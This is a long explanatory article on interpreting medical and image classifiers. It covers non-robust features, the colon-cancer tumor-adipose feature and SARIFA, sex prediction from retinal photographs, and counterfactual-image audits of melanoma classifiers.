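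The patterns are also hard to remove by cleaning the data. Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images meant to contain only robust features. It labelled 84.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Under attacks of size 8/255, it labelled only 2.0% correctly, while an adversarially trained network labelled 61.6% correctly. Most of the successful attacks worked through non-robust features, which the network had apparently rebuilt from the cleaned images.

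Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has room for, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, they could make attacks easier or harder by changing the amount of superposition. They also found that adversarial training alters the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network. These results could mean that some features are meaningful individually and that the strange behaviour comes from their overlap. The two accounts may be compatible, though. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarially trained networks drop their non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together.

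### Photographs that nobody has altered

Invisible patterns matter even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Both networks classified 66.1% of the photographs correctly, only the ordinary network did so for 10.0%, only the adversarially trained one for 4.3%, and neither for 19.6%. Non-robust patterns may therefore help the ordinary network with one photograph in ten and mislead it on about one in 23. These estimates are rough because any two networks disagree about some photographs.

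Filtering fine detail out of the photographs gave more direct evidence. On photographs that only the ordinary network had labelled correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7%. On those that only the adversarially trained network had labelled correctly, a milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%. Some of each change is inevitable, because an accuracy of 100% or zero can move in only one direction. But on photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, the milder filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy only to 85.1%, so fine detail mattered much less for those photographs.

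Zhang and colleagues then took the fine detail from photographs that had misled the ordinary network and transferred it to photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. The ordinary network repeated its mistake in only 0.17% of cases, whereas it should have done so often if the detail had a fixed meaning, such as "frog". The effect of the detail seems to depend on the rest of the photograph, so even with a good description of the detail alone, nobody could predict what the network will do.

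The same kind of pattern occurs in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained on the altered images reached 59.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%. They used only random targets, so Goh's faint traces of visible features may explain part of this. They also compared ordinary with adversarially trained networks, on the original test images and on versions with blur, noise and other damage:

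| Images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

A hospital whose images always come from the same well-maintained scanner might prefer the ordinary network, but a hospital that receives images of varying quality would do better with the adversarially trained network. Chest X-rays for pneumonia were an exception, because the adversarially trained network did not do best on the damaged images. Mouton and colleagues think non-robust features probably make a classifier less trustworthy, but they point out that nobody knows which network doctors would choose.

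### Promising to explain every feature

Specialists had overlooked some visible cues in medical images, and someone who finds such a cue can point it out to others. People cannot recognize a non-robust feature, almost by definition, because an attacker can reverse its value without making a change that a person would notice. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, we cannot expect explanations of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to how it works. They also warn that methods designed to produce clear, natural-looking explanations may hide the features the network uses.

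That conclusion is a little too strong if "meaningful" includes anything people can write down and calculate, such as the seventh formula for particle jets. But photographs have no ready list of formulas to search, and the transplant experiment suggests that a pattern's effect depends on the photograph around it. Many of these features therefore seem unlikely to have a short description that lets people predict the network's output.

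A company that sells an ordinary image classifier should therefore not promise to explain every learned feature in human terms. It can measure how much the classifier depends on features that people can't see, for example by filtering fine detail out of the images or by comparing the classifier with an adversarially trained version. It could also sell the adversarially trained version and accept more errors on clean images. It would still have to test whether people can recognise and describe the remaining features, because a feature that survives tiny changes to the pixels may still mean nothing to people.

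## Colon cancer slides: a learned feature that pathologists learned to score

People can easily see some learned features once they look for them. Researchers at Google found one such feature in colon cancer using a network that predicts survival, and two pathologists in Italy then learned to score it with an ordinary microscope.

When a surgeon removes a colon tumor, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it to judge how dangerous it is. Patients whose cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes (stage III) usually have chemotherapy after the operation. Chemotherapy benefits only a small share of stage II patients, whose cancer has not reached the nodes, and doctors have trouble telling which ones. A better prediction of survival could therefore change treatment for stage II patients.

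### A network trained on survival

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained and tuned a network to predict survival, using slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III disease. The slides came from the archive of the Medical University of Graz in Austria. A separate network first located the tumor on each slide. The survival network then learned from those regions and from records of who had died of the cancer and when, with no labels for anything else in the tissue.

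The survival network receives the tumor image cut into square patches about half a millimetre wide. It turns each patch into an embedding and averages the embeddings. The patient's risk score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that average embedding. Averages and weighted sums are linear, so the patient's score is also the average of the scores the patches would get individually.

Training works by comparing patients. For each death from the cancer, the program takes everyone who was still under observation at that point and uses their scores to calculate the probability that this patient would be the next to die. If there are three patients, and the one who died has a score of 1 while the other two have scores of 0, the probability is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁰), or about 58%. The program adjusts the weights to make these probabilities as high as possible.

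Wulczyn and colleagues tested the network on 1,239 other patients from the same years and 738 from later years. Its AUC for predicting death from the cancer within five years was 0.698 in the first group and 0.686 in the second. Nine features that doctors already record, including age, tumor depth and spread to the lymph nodes, did about as well, with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.683. Combining the network's score with them raised the AUCs to 0.733 and 0.721, so the score includes information from the slides that the nine features don't.

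### From 200 clusters to one feature

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers tried to predict its scores with a linear formula using the nine clinical features. R², the share of the variation in the scores that the formula accounts for, was only 0.18. Wulczyn and Liu (2023) recall in *Learning from deep learning* that common interpretability techniques gave no clear insights either.

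The researchers therefore made new features with the help of an existing network that judges whether everyday photographs look alike. Its training had involved no tissue and no survival data. The procedure was:

1. Use the similarity network to compute an embedding for each of 100,000 tumor patches.
2. Sort the embeddings into 200 clusters with a method called k-means. It starts with 200 centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats until little changes.
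3. For each test patient, calculate what percentage of the tumor's patches falls into each cluster.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the survival network's score from these 200 percentages.

R² rose to 0.73 for the first group of test patients and 0.80 for the second. With only ten clusters, chosen one at a time to raise R² as much as possible, it was 0.57 and 0.61. The researchers fitted the formula separately to each group, so these figures measure how closely it fits those patients' scores, not how well it would predict new patients' scores.

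Pathologists then described each of the ten clusters from 15 typical patches, all from different patients, without any other information about the cluster. The patches in one cluster show small groups of tumor cells that have lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue, next to a large amount of fat. The researchers named this the tumor-adipose feature. The survival network gives such patches far higher scores than patches from any other cluster, or patches in which pathologists had marked a known warning sign:

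| Kind of patch | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tumor-adipose feature | 2.76 |
| Tumor inside lymph or blood vessels | 1.03 |
| Highest-scoring of the other 199 clusters | 0.97 |
| Tumor growing along nerves | 0.75 |
| Polyp | −0.86 |

On its own, the percentage of a patient's patches in the tumor-adipose cluster had an AUC of 0.661 in the first group and 0.682 in the second, almost the same as the whole network's AUC there.

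Another of the ten clusters contained out-of-focus patches, which were associated with a lower risk score. Blur has nothing to do with cancer, so a network that relied on it would be using a shortcut. But most of the blurred patches also show tumor that still resembles normal tissue, which may explain their low scores just as well. An auditor who read the ten descriptions would know to check whether the network relies on blur.

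### A test of recognition

Five people were then tested on recognising the tumor-adipose feature. They studied 50 patches from the cluster and practised on 50 more with feedback. They then sorted 200 new patches, half of them from the cluster, so guessing would give 50%. The two pathologists in the group got 87.0% and 90.5% right, and the other three got 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

The correct answers were the clustering program's own labels, so the test measured whether people could recognise the cluster, not what the survival network responds to. All five people tested had co-written the paper. The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the program, so they may have shared an idea of the feature that differed slightly from the cluster.

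Everyone in the test had learned from examples, and nobody tried to sort patches using only the written description.

### Scoring patients in Monza

Scoring a patient is harder than recognising single patches, because a patient's tumor may fill many slides. L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tried patient scoring at a hospital in Monza, Italy, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists there, with 8 and 12 years of experience in digestive diseases, studied and discussed the example patches from Graz. They also looked at images of the feature at several magnifications, with the surrounding tissue, and practised on cases from their own archive until they applied the same standard. They settled on four levels: absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) and widespread.

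The two pathologists then examined glass slides from 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer under a microscope, without knowing who had survived. Each scored every case alone before they discussed their disagreements. They found the feature in 120 patients and rated it as widespread in 63.

The pathologists chose the same level in 72% of cases, and in 90% they agreed on whether the feature was widespread. They would often agree on this by chance, because the feature is not widespread in most cases. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement here was about 68%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues compare this with earlier studies of two established warning signs on ordinary stained slides. Kappa was 0.23 to 0.28 for tumor inside vessels and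 0.41 to 0.93 for tumor budding, in which single cells or tiny groups break away at the tumor's edge.

After four years, 29 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature were alive (46%), compared with 135 of the other 195 (69%). After adjustment for stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Adjusting also for age, sex and several other known features lowered the ratio only to 1.79.

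Smaller amounts of the feature made no measurable difference, with ratios of 0.91 for unifocal cases and 1.00 for multifocal ones. The main planned test, which combined multifocal and widespread cases, gave a ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause. The ratio for death from the cancer itself was 1.86, but it was based on only 36 deaths and was not statistically significant.

The study was small, with two pathologists at one hospital, and Google helped to design it and analyse the results. Still, the feature had now predicted survival in another country, with scores from people instead of software. A pathologist can use the feature this way without trusting the network or having a copy of it. The evidence for the feature comes from patients' survival, and would be just as strong if the clusters had completely misrepresented the network.

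### SARIFA: nearly the same feature, found without a network

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile noticed something very similar in their routine work. In some aggressive tumors, cancer cells grow straight into the surrounding fat, and the tissue shows no reaction. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (Martin, Grosser and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into a definition five months after the Graz paper appeared. A tumor is SARIFA-positive if its outer edge has at least one spot where a tumor gland, or a group of at least five tumor cells, directly touches fat, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between.

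Two of the paper's authors applied the definition to 449 tumors that had grown into fat and scored 25% as positive. The kappas for their agreement were 0.87 and 0.77 in two groups of patients. In a timed sample, one of them took an average of 21 seconds per case. In the earlier group, 26% of patients with positive tumors died of colon cancer during the study, compared with 9% of the others. In the later group, patients with positive tumors also died sooner, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis included other known risk factors.

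Researchers from both projects then compared the two features by checking the published patches from Graz against the SARIFA definition (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024, *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*). All 25 patches closest to the centre of the tumor-adipose cluster met the definition, but only 117 of the 175 patches from the whole cluster did (66.9%). None of 125 patches from other clusters met it. The patches from the tumor-adipose cluster that failed often had some scar-like tissue or inflammation between the tumor and the fat. In others, only mucus touched the fat, or what looked like tumor cells were immune cells or nerve tissue.

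These differences may matter to patients. Of 138 tumors without direct contact, 45 still had the tumor-adipose feature, and those 45 patients did not die significantly sooner than the other 93. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result suggests that direct contact accounts for most of the risk. If so, the Augsburg definition is a more precise version of what the clusters captured. Reitsam and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the clusters are less precise because each patch summarises several hundred cells, while a pathologist can look at individual ones.

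The pathologists in Monza may also have learned something closer to SARIFA than to the original cluster, since nine of the ten example images published with their study show direct contact. They learned the feature from a machine, but people could evidently discover it without one. Two groups reached it by very different routes, which is good evidence that the pattern is more than a quirk of one network or archive.

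### Evidence and clinical use up to 2026

Most of the later evidence is about SARIFA. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from seven groups of patients, totaling 5,932 people. After adjustment for other risk factors, patients with SARIFA-positive tumors died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies looked back at old cases, and there were too few to check whether negative results had gone unpublished. Reitsam and colleagues want studies that score patients first and then follow them. Two of the paper's four authors had helped to develop SARIFA.

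Neither feature is yet a standard part of a pathology report. According to *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (2025), the World Health Organization's classification calls for three features that pathologists judge from the tissue's appearance: tumor budding, grade and subtype. Reitsam and colleagues wrote in their 2024 comparison that, as far as they knew, no tissue feature first discovered by deep learning had entered routine practice.

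A Dutch study, *Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer* (2025), could not score 490 cases, often because the single available slide did not include the border between tumor and fat. The feature may be less useful in other cancers. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues, 2026) found only one study of patients with prostate cancer, and that study found no significant differences in survival.

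Networks that give doctors only a risk score may reach hospitals sooner. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, write that commercial versions are approaching clinical use. They studied the scores that another survival network, trained on German patients, gave more than 4,000 people. In a subset of 349, SARIFA-positive tumors had 8.44 times the odds of a high-risk rating compared with SARIFA-negative tumors, after adjusting for tumor depth and spread to the lymph nodes. This network, too, apparently responds to contact between tumor and fat, or to something that accompanies it.

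But SARIFA, depth and lymph nodes together explained only 29.6% of the variation in that network's scores. In an American dataset, the network also put a disproportionate share of Black patients in the high-risk group. The numbers were small and the cause is unknown, but an auditor who knew only that the network responds to fat would have had no reason to suspect this disparity.

### Why fat might matter

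Wulczyn and colleagues found that the tumor-adipose feature predicted survival even among patients whose tumors were all in the same depth category. The feature could have predicted survival just by reflecting depth, which doctors already record, because a tumor usually has to grow through most of the bowel wall before it reaches much fat.

Treatment could also distort the result, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma, though here it probably weakened the finding instead of creating it. In the later Augsburg group, 47% of patients with SARIFA-positive tumors received chemotherapy, compared with 30% of the others. If the chemotherapy helped, it would have made the feature look less dangerous than it is.

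Researchers have proposed several biological causes. Fat cells may feed the tumor, since two genes involved in taking up and transporting fatty acids are more active in tumors with either feature. The tumor may produce enzymes that break down the tissue between it and the fat. Patients with SARIFA-positive tumors also have fewer natural killer cells, immune cells that attack tumors. *Distinct NK cell dynamics in SARIFA positive colorectal cancer patients* (2026) reports that immune differences persist after surgeons remove the tumor, so part of the cause may lie in the patient. This evidence is correlational, and a review of SARIFA across cancers, *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes* (2026), describes the mechanisms as "incompletely understood".

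Doctors use warning signs whose causes they don't know. Not knowing the cause matters more when they choose a treatment, because a feature that predicts death doesn't show which drug would prevent it.

### How much of the network the clusters explain

The clusters come from the similarity network, so they can only approximate what the survival network uses. A patient's score is the average of their patches' scores, so if every patch in a cluster had the same score, the 200 percentages would predict each patient's score exactly. The unexplained 20–27% of the variation must come from differences between patches in the same cluster. These differences are large even in the tumor-adipose cluster, where the middle half of the patch scores runs from 1.66 to 3.74. The survival network evidently distinguishes between patches that a pathologist would give the same name, and nobody has described how.

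Given the averaging, a tumor should have a higher risk score if more of it consists of typical tumor-adipose patches. But this doesn't show that the fat is responsible, because the network could be responding to the shape of the tumor cells or to anything else that tends to occur beside fat. A direct test, which Wulczyn and colleagues did not do, would change only the fat in a patch and check whether the score falls. It could use counterfactual images, which are generated versions of an image changed just enough to alter the output.

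Another way to deal with the approximation is to drop the survival network and use the clusters as features. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (Krogue, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) did this to predict whether a tumor had spread to the lymph nodes. The model was a logistic regression on six clinical features and the percentage of patches in each of five clusters, one of which consists mostly of fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumor cells. Adding the clusters raised the AUC from 0.716 to 0.740 for patients at Stanford, although the confidence interval for the gain just included zero. People can read the single weight the regression gives each cluster, but the method still assigns patches to clusters using an embedding they can't interpret.

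Krogue and colleagues also found that an early version of their model had learned a shortcut. Staff in Graz had scanned most of the stage II training slides before the stage III slides, and something about the images changed at a certain date. The model gave higher probabilities of spread to patients whose slides were scanned after that date, even among patients without any spread. The researchers checked the scanning notes, the file data and the slides but could not find what had changed, so they removed every training case scanned before that date.

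Wulczyn and colleagues had trained their survival network on slides from the same archive, and patients with stage III disease die of it more often, so the network may have learned the same trace of the scanning date. If it did, pathologists could not have found the trace by describing patches, because even people who were looking for it couldn't see it.

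## Eye and skin photographs: generated images that show what a classifier responds to

Pathologists could recognise the tumor-adipose feature once they had seen typical examples. Networks can also predict a patient's sex quite reliably from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists had not noticed was possible despite looking into living eyes since the mid-1800s. Researchers can still only partly explain how the networks do this.

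### Predicting sex from the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye in colour. Its main landmarks are the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the blood vessels branch out, and the macula, whose centre, the fovea, gives the sharpest vision. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted sex from such photographs with an AUC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with an AUC of 0.93 that doctors built without writing code, using a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically.

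The prediction has no medical use, but it makes a good test case because specialists cannot do the task. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise.

On photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, Korot and colleagues' network was right 85.4% of the time when the fovea was healthy and 69.4% when it was diseased, so it probably uses something near the fovea. It was also right on 77.0% of 714 photographs that did not show the landmarks clearly enough for specialists to grade, compared with 86.5% of those they could grade. Korot and colleagues suspect that the network responds to differences in brightness too subtle for people to see.

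### What human-measured features achieve

Ophthalmologists in Kagoshima, Japan, built a classifier from human-defined features instead. They photographed 112 eyes of young adults and measured about 40 quantities, such as the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it. Logistic regression on these measurements had an AUC of 0.78. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023), women's retinas were greener and bluer than men's, their discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea.

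The gap between 0.78 and the two networks looks like the price of using human-defined features, and Korot and colleagues interpret it that way. But the amounts of training data are very different. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, list results for networks trained on much smaller collections, including their own from 2023:

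| Classifier | Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 2018 | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Network, 2021 | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Network, 2023 | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Human-measured features, 2020 | 111 | 0.78 |

Two other networks, trained on about 2,000 photographs each, scored 0.60 and 0.71. With little data, the measurements seem to do at least as well as a network, but how they would do with 170,000 photographs is unknown. The patients also differed in age and nationality.

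Yamashita and colleagues later followed 109 schoolchildren. A classifier using 54 measurements predicted the children's sex with an AUC of 0.56 at an average age of 8.5 and 0.73 at 11.5, when many children have entered puberty. Even at 11.5, only five of the measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and about three would be expected to differ by chance. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the sexes differ in many small ways, which a classifier can combine. Doctors had compared only a few features, each of which overlaps heavily between the sexes.

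### An exchange over vessels and colour

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) answered the Kagoshima paper in a letter with the same title, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They began by training a network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it predicted sex with 82.9% accuracy. They then covered each part of a photograph in turn with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the 120 photographs they tried, and covering the centre of the macula had a strong effect in about half.

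Finding out what mattered in those places took much longer. Ophthalmologists' suggestions ranged from the thickness of the tissue behind the retina to traces of mascara. Dieck and colleagues marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of the marks barely separated men from women. Most women have two X chromosomes, only one of which is active in each cell, and the researchers also tested whether the network was detecting a retinal pattern caused by this. They dropped the idea when the network labelled 33 of 36 photographs of people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome, as female. They noticed the angles between the vessels that leave the disc only after looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently.

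Both teams therefore arrived at vessel angles, one from known anatomy and the other from a network. They disagreed about colour. Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference, but their processing had evened out the colour in their photographs, and they accept that colour probably carries information too.

They also tested whether people could use the angles. In an online quiz, they explained the rule, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then gave 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than the others. The best scores were around 70%, still well below the network's. Dieck and colleagues infer that the network uses further features "which remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

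In 2023, Yamashita and colleagues instead recommended measuring as many features as possible, because measuring only the regions that a map highlights gives a few overlapping measurements and poor accuracy. Delavari and colleagues object that the Kagoshima team tested about 40 measurements on the same eyes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They add that doctors chose these features, and a network may not use them.

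### From maps to hypotheses

As a compromise, Delavari and colleagues proposed using maps of a network only as a source of ideas. They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes and mapped the regions that most affected its output. From these maps they listed 14 specific differences that might exist between men's and women's retinas. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine were significant. They then measured those nine in another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests, and five were still significant. In men's eyes, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

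The researchers then taught these differences to the 26 ophthalmologists who had been at chance, and their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. The quiz by Dieck and colleagues had taught mainly one kind of feature, so the new list may have been better teaching material. Several items on the list probably overlap, though, since a longer network of vessels is also likely to have more branches.

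These tests are strong evidence about retinas, but they did not involve the network. Delavari and colleagues did not alter the vessels in a photograph to check whether the network's output changed. The network may use the five differences, or others that correlate with them. With an AUC of 0.73, it may also have missed much of what the larger networks found.

### Heat maps show where, not what

These studies use heat maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it affects the classifier's output. The simplest way to make one is to cover parts of the image with a grey square. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works backwards from the output to a late layer of the network to calculate how much each region contributed.

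A heat map that highlights the optic disc could mean that the network responds to the disc's shape, its colour or the vessels that cross it. Delavari and colleagues faced this ambiguity in 2025 with photographs of patients who had diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The maps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggested that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula and men to the growth of abnormal vessels, but noted that the maps do not show whether the network uses either kind of damage.

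Heat maps are least helpful when the evidence is a texture or a colour. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of pneumonia, which appears in a chest X-ray as a cloudy area. A layperson cannot tell from a patch of colour over the lung that the cloudiness matters. In the paper's experiment, people without medical training understood a pneumonia classifier better when they saw altered X-rays than when they saw either of two kinds of heat map. They also trusted the classifier more, which is useful only if the classifier is reliable.

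### How to make a counterfactual image

Comparing a counterfactual image with the original shows what had to change to alter the classifier's output, and where. The program that makes the image has to take the classifier into account. Mertes and colleagues explain that a program trained only to turn images of healthy lungs into images of diseased ones would also show differences that the classifier ignores.

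Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, made counterfactual images for a classifier that detects diabetic retinopathy. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on fundus photographs with known diagnoses.
2. Separately train a diffusion model, which learns to make realistic images by removing noise. During training, a program adds noise to real photographs over 1,000 steps until nothing else is visible, and the model learns to undo each step.
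3. Take the photograph to be explained and add noise for only half of those steps, so that some of its structure survives.
4. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, also push the image slightly towards a higher score for the target class and back towards the original photograph.
5. Run the classifier on the finished image to check that its output has changed.

Turning an image of a healthy retina into one of a diseased retina this way adds spots that look like small bleeds and fatty deposits, while the main vessels stay roughly where they were. The reverse change removes such spots.

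The fourth step is difficult because the easiest way to raise an ordinary network's score is usually an invisible change, like those in adversarial examples, so the finished image can look the same as the original. An adversarially trained network leads to visible changes, but the one used here was less accurate than the ordinary network (90.0% compared with 92.4%). Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore combined the two, taking the direction of change from the adversarially trained network and adjusting it to stay close to the ordinary network's direction.

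### What ophthalmologists made of the retinal images

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three fundus images, two of them real. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the images generated by an older method, which tended to hide damage under artificial-looking vessels.

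In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether a retina was healthy or diseased. They got 81% of real images right and 78% of generated ones. For generated images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the class the program had aimed for. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the test used only 20 images of each kind, and the researchers had chosen generated images that most people in the first test had taken for real.

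The method did less well on cross-sectional scans of the retina. Ophthalmologists spotted 66.7% of the generated healthy scans, partly because the program filled in cavities but did not restore the normal thickness of the retina.

These ratings show that the fundus images look real and that specialists can recognize the disease in them, but not that the images accurately reflect what the classifier responds to. Nobody asked the ophthalmologists to say what the classifier relies on or to predict its output for a new photograph.

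### Five skin-lesion classifiers

The most thorough use of counterfactual images so far is an audit of classifiers for melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five:

- DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier whose makers reported that it performed as well as dermatologists.
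- ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier. A later version has approval for use in Europe, but its makers declined to share it.
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps for the public. The researchers extracted both networks from the apps' installation files.
- SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 melanoma contest, with three networks instead of 90.

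The task was to distinguish melanomas from harmless growths that resemble them, such as moles. The auditors used dermoscopic images, which come from a magnifying instrument that shows structures below the skin's surface, and clinical images, which come from ordinary cameras. They also tested all five classifiers on 282 clinical images that none of the developers could have used for training. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily, so the auditors were partly trying to find out why.

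Heat maps would have helped little here. A mole's colour and the pattern of its pigment occupy the same pixels, so a map would highlight the mole whichever one the classifier used. A colour cast covers the whole picture, so a map could not show it as a particular region.

### How the auditors generated the images

DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator for each classifier and each kind of image, ten in all. A generator takes a photograph and a target score, and produces an altered photograph. Its training has three goals:

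- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell the altered photograph from a real one.
- The classifier should give the altered photograph the target score.
- Running the altered photograph back through the generator with the original score should restore the original photograph, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The auditors adapted an existing method and corrected an important flaw in it. The old discriminator compared each altered photograph with real ones that had a similar score. If high-scoring photographs often contained a ruler, the old generator could learn to add one, even if the classifier ignored rulers, because the ruler made the altered photograph harder to distinguish from the real ones. The new discriminator compares altered photographs with real ones of any score, so adding an irrelevant ruler brings no advantage.

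For each original photograph, the generator made two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The dermatologists compared these with each other instead of with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything, both versions will be blurred, so nobody will mistake the blur for a cue that the classifier uses.

### How dermatologists labelled the changes

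Two dermatologists first discarded images with obvious flaws. The auditors kept an original only if its altered versions for all five classifiers passed this check. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, each with one pair of images per classifier, for a total of 960 pairs. The dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image had the higher score. Each spent half an hour on every 20 pairs, or about 24 hours in total.

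For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then wrote down every difference they noticed and its direction, such as "skin lines more prominent". After each dermatologist had labelled 100 pairs, the auditors grouped the descriptions into a standard list. The dermatologists used this list for the remaining pairs but could still add new descriptions. The auditors then counted how often each difference appeared and whether it was associated with the benign or the malignant version.

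### Sound cues and suspect ones

The table gives some of the main results, with the auditors' view of each cue:

| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, with one exception | Dermatologists use it |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | Dermatologists use it |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Dermatologists use it |
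| Bluish-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, mainly in SIIM-ISIC | A known sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in guidelines, but may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images | May only show where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | Almost certainly an effect of lighting or camera |
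| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in clinical images | May reflect lighting or skin tone |

For every classifier, the most common difference between the paired images was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The classifiers treated darker lesions as more dangerous, except ModelDerm, which treated them as less dangerous in dermoscopic images. Its makers had trained it only on clinical images.

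Darker surrounding skin is the most worrying cue. It was the second most common difference in clinical images, and it appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. SIIM-ISIC also had the highest AUC of the five classifiers on clinical images, so AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. The generated images cannot show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone itself or to dim lighting. Either could harm patients with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

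Some suspect cues may carry real information. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. But some classifiers treated the spots as a sign of melanoma and others as a sign of a benign lesion, so at least some classifiers are probably using the spots for another reason.

Most classifiers agreed with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more dangerous. Scanoma agreed with them most closely, although other classifiers were more accurate.

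The generated images also helped to explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign mole as malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment. The dermatologists among the auditors would have biopsied the mole for the same reasons. Another false alarm was harder to justify because it depended partly on a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin.

### Testing one cue directly

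DeGrave and colleagues wanted to check their findings by changing only one cue at a time. No reliable tool exists for doing this with most cues, such as a network of pigment, but colour is easy to change with a formula. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the five classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised Scanoma's. The labelled pairs had shown changes in the same directions.

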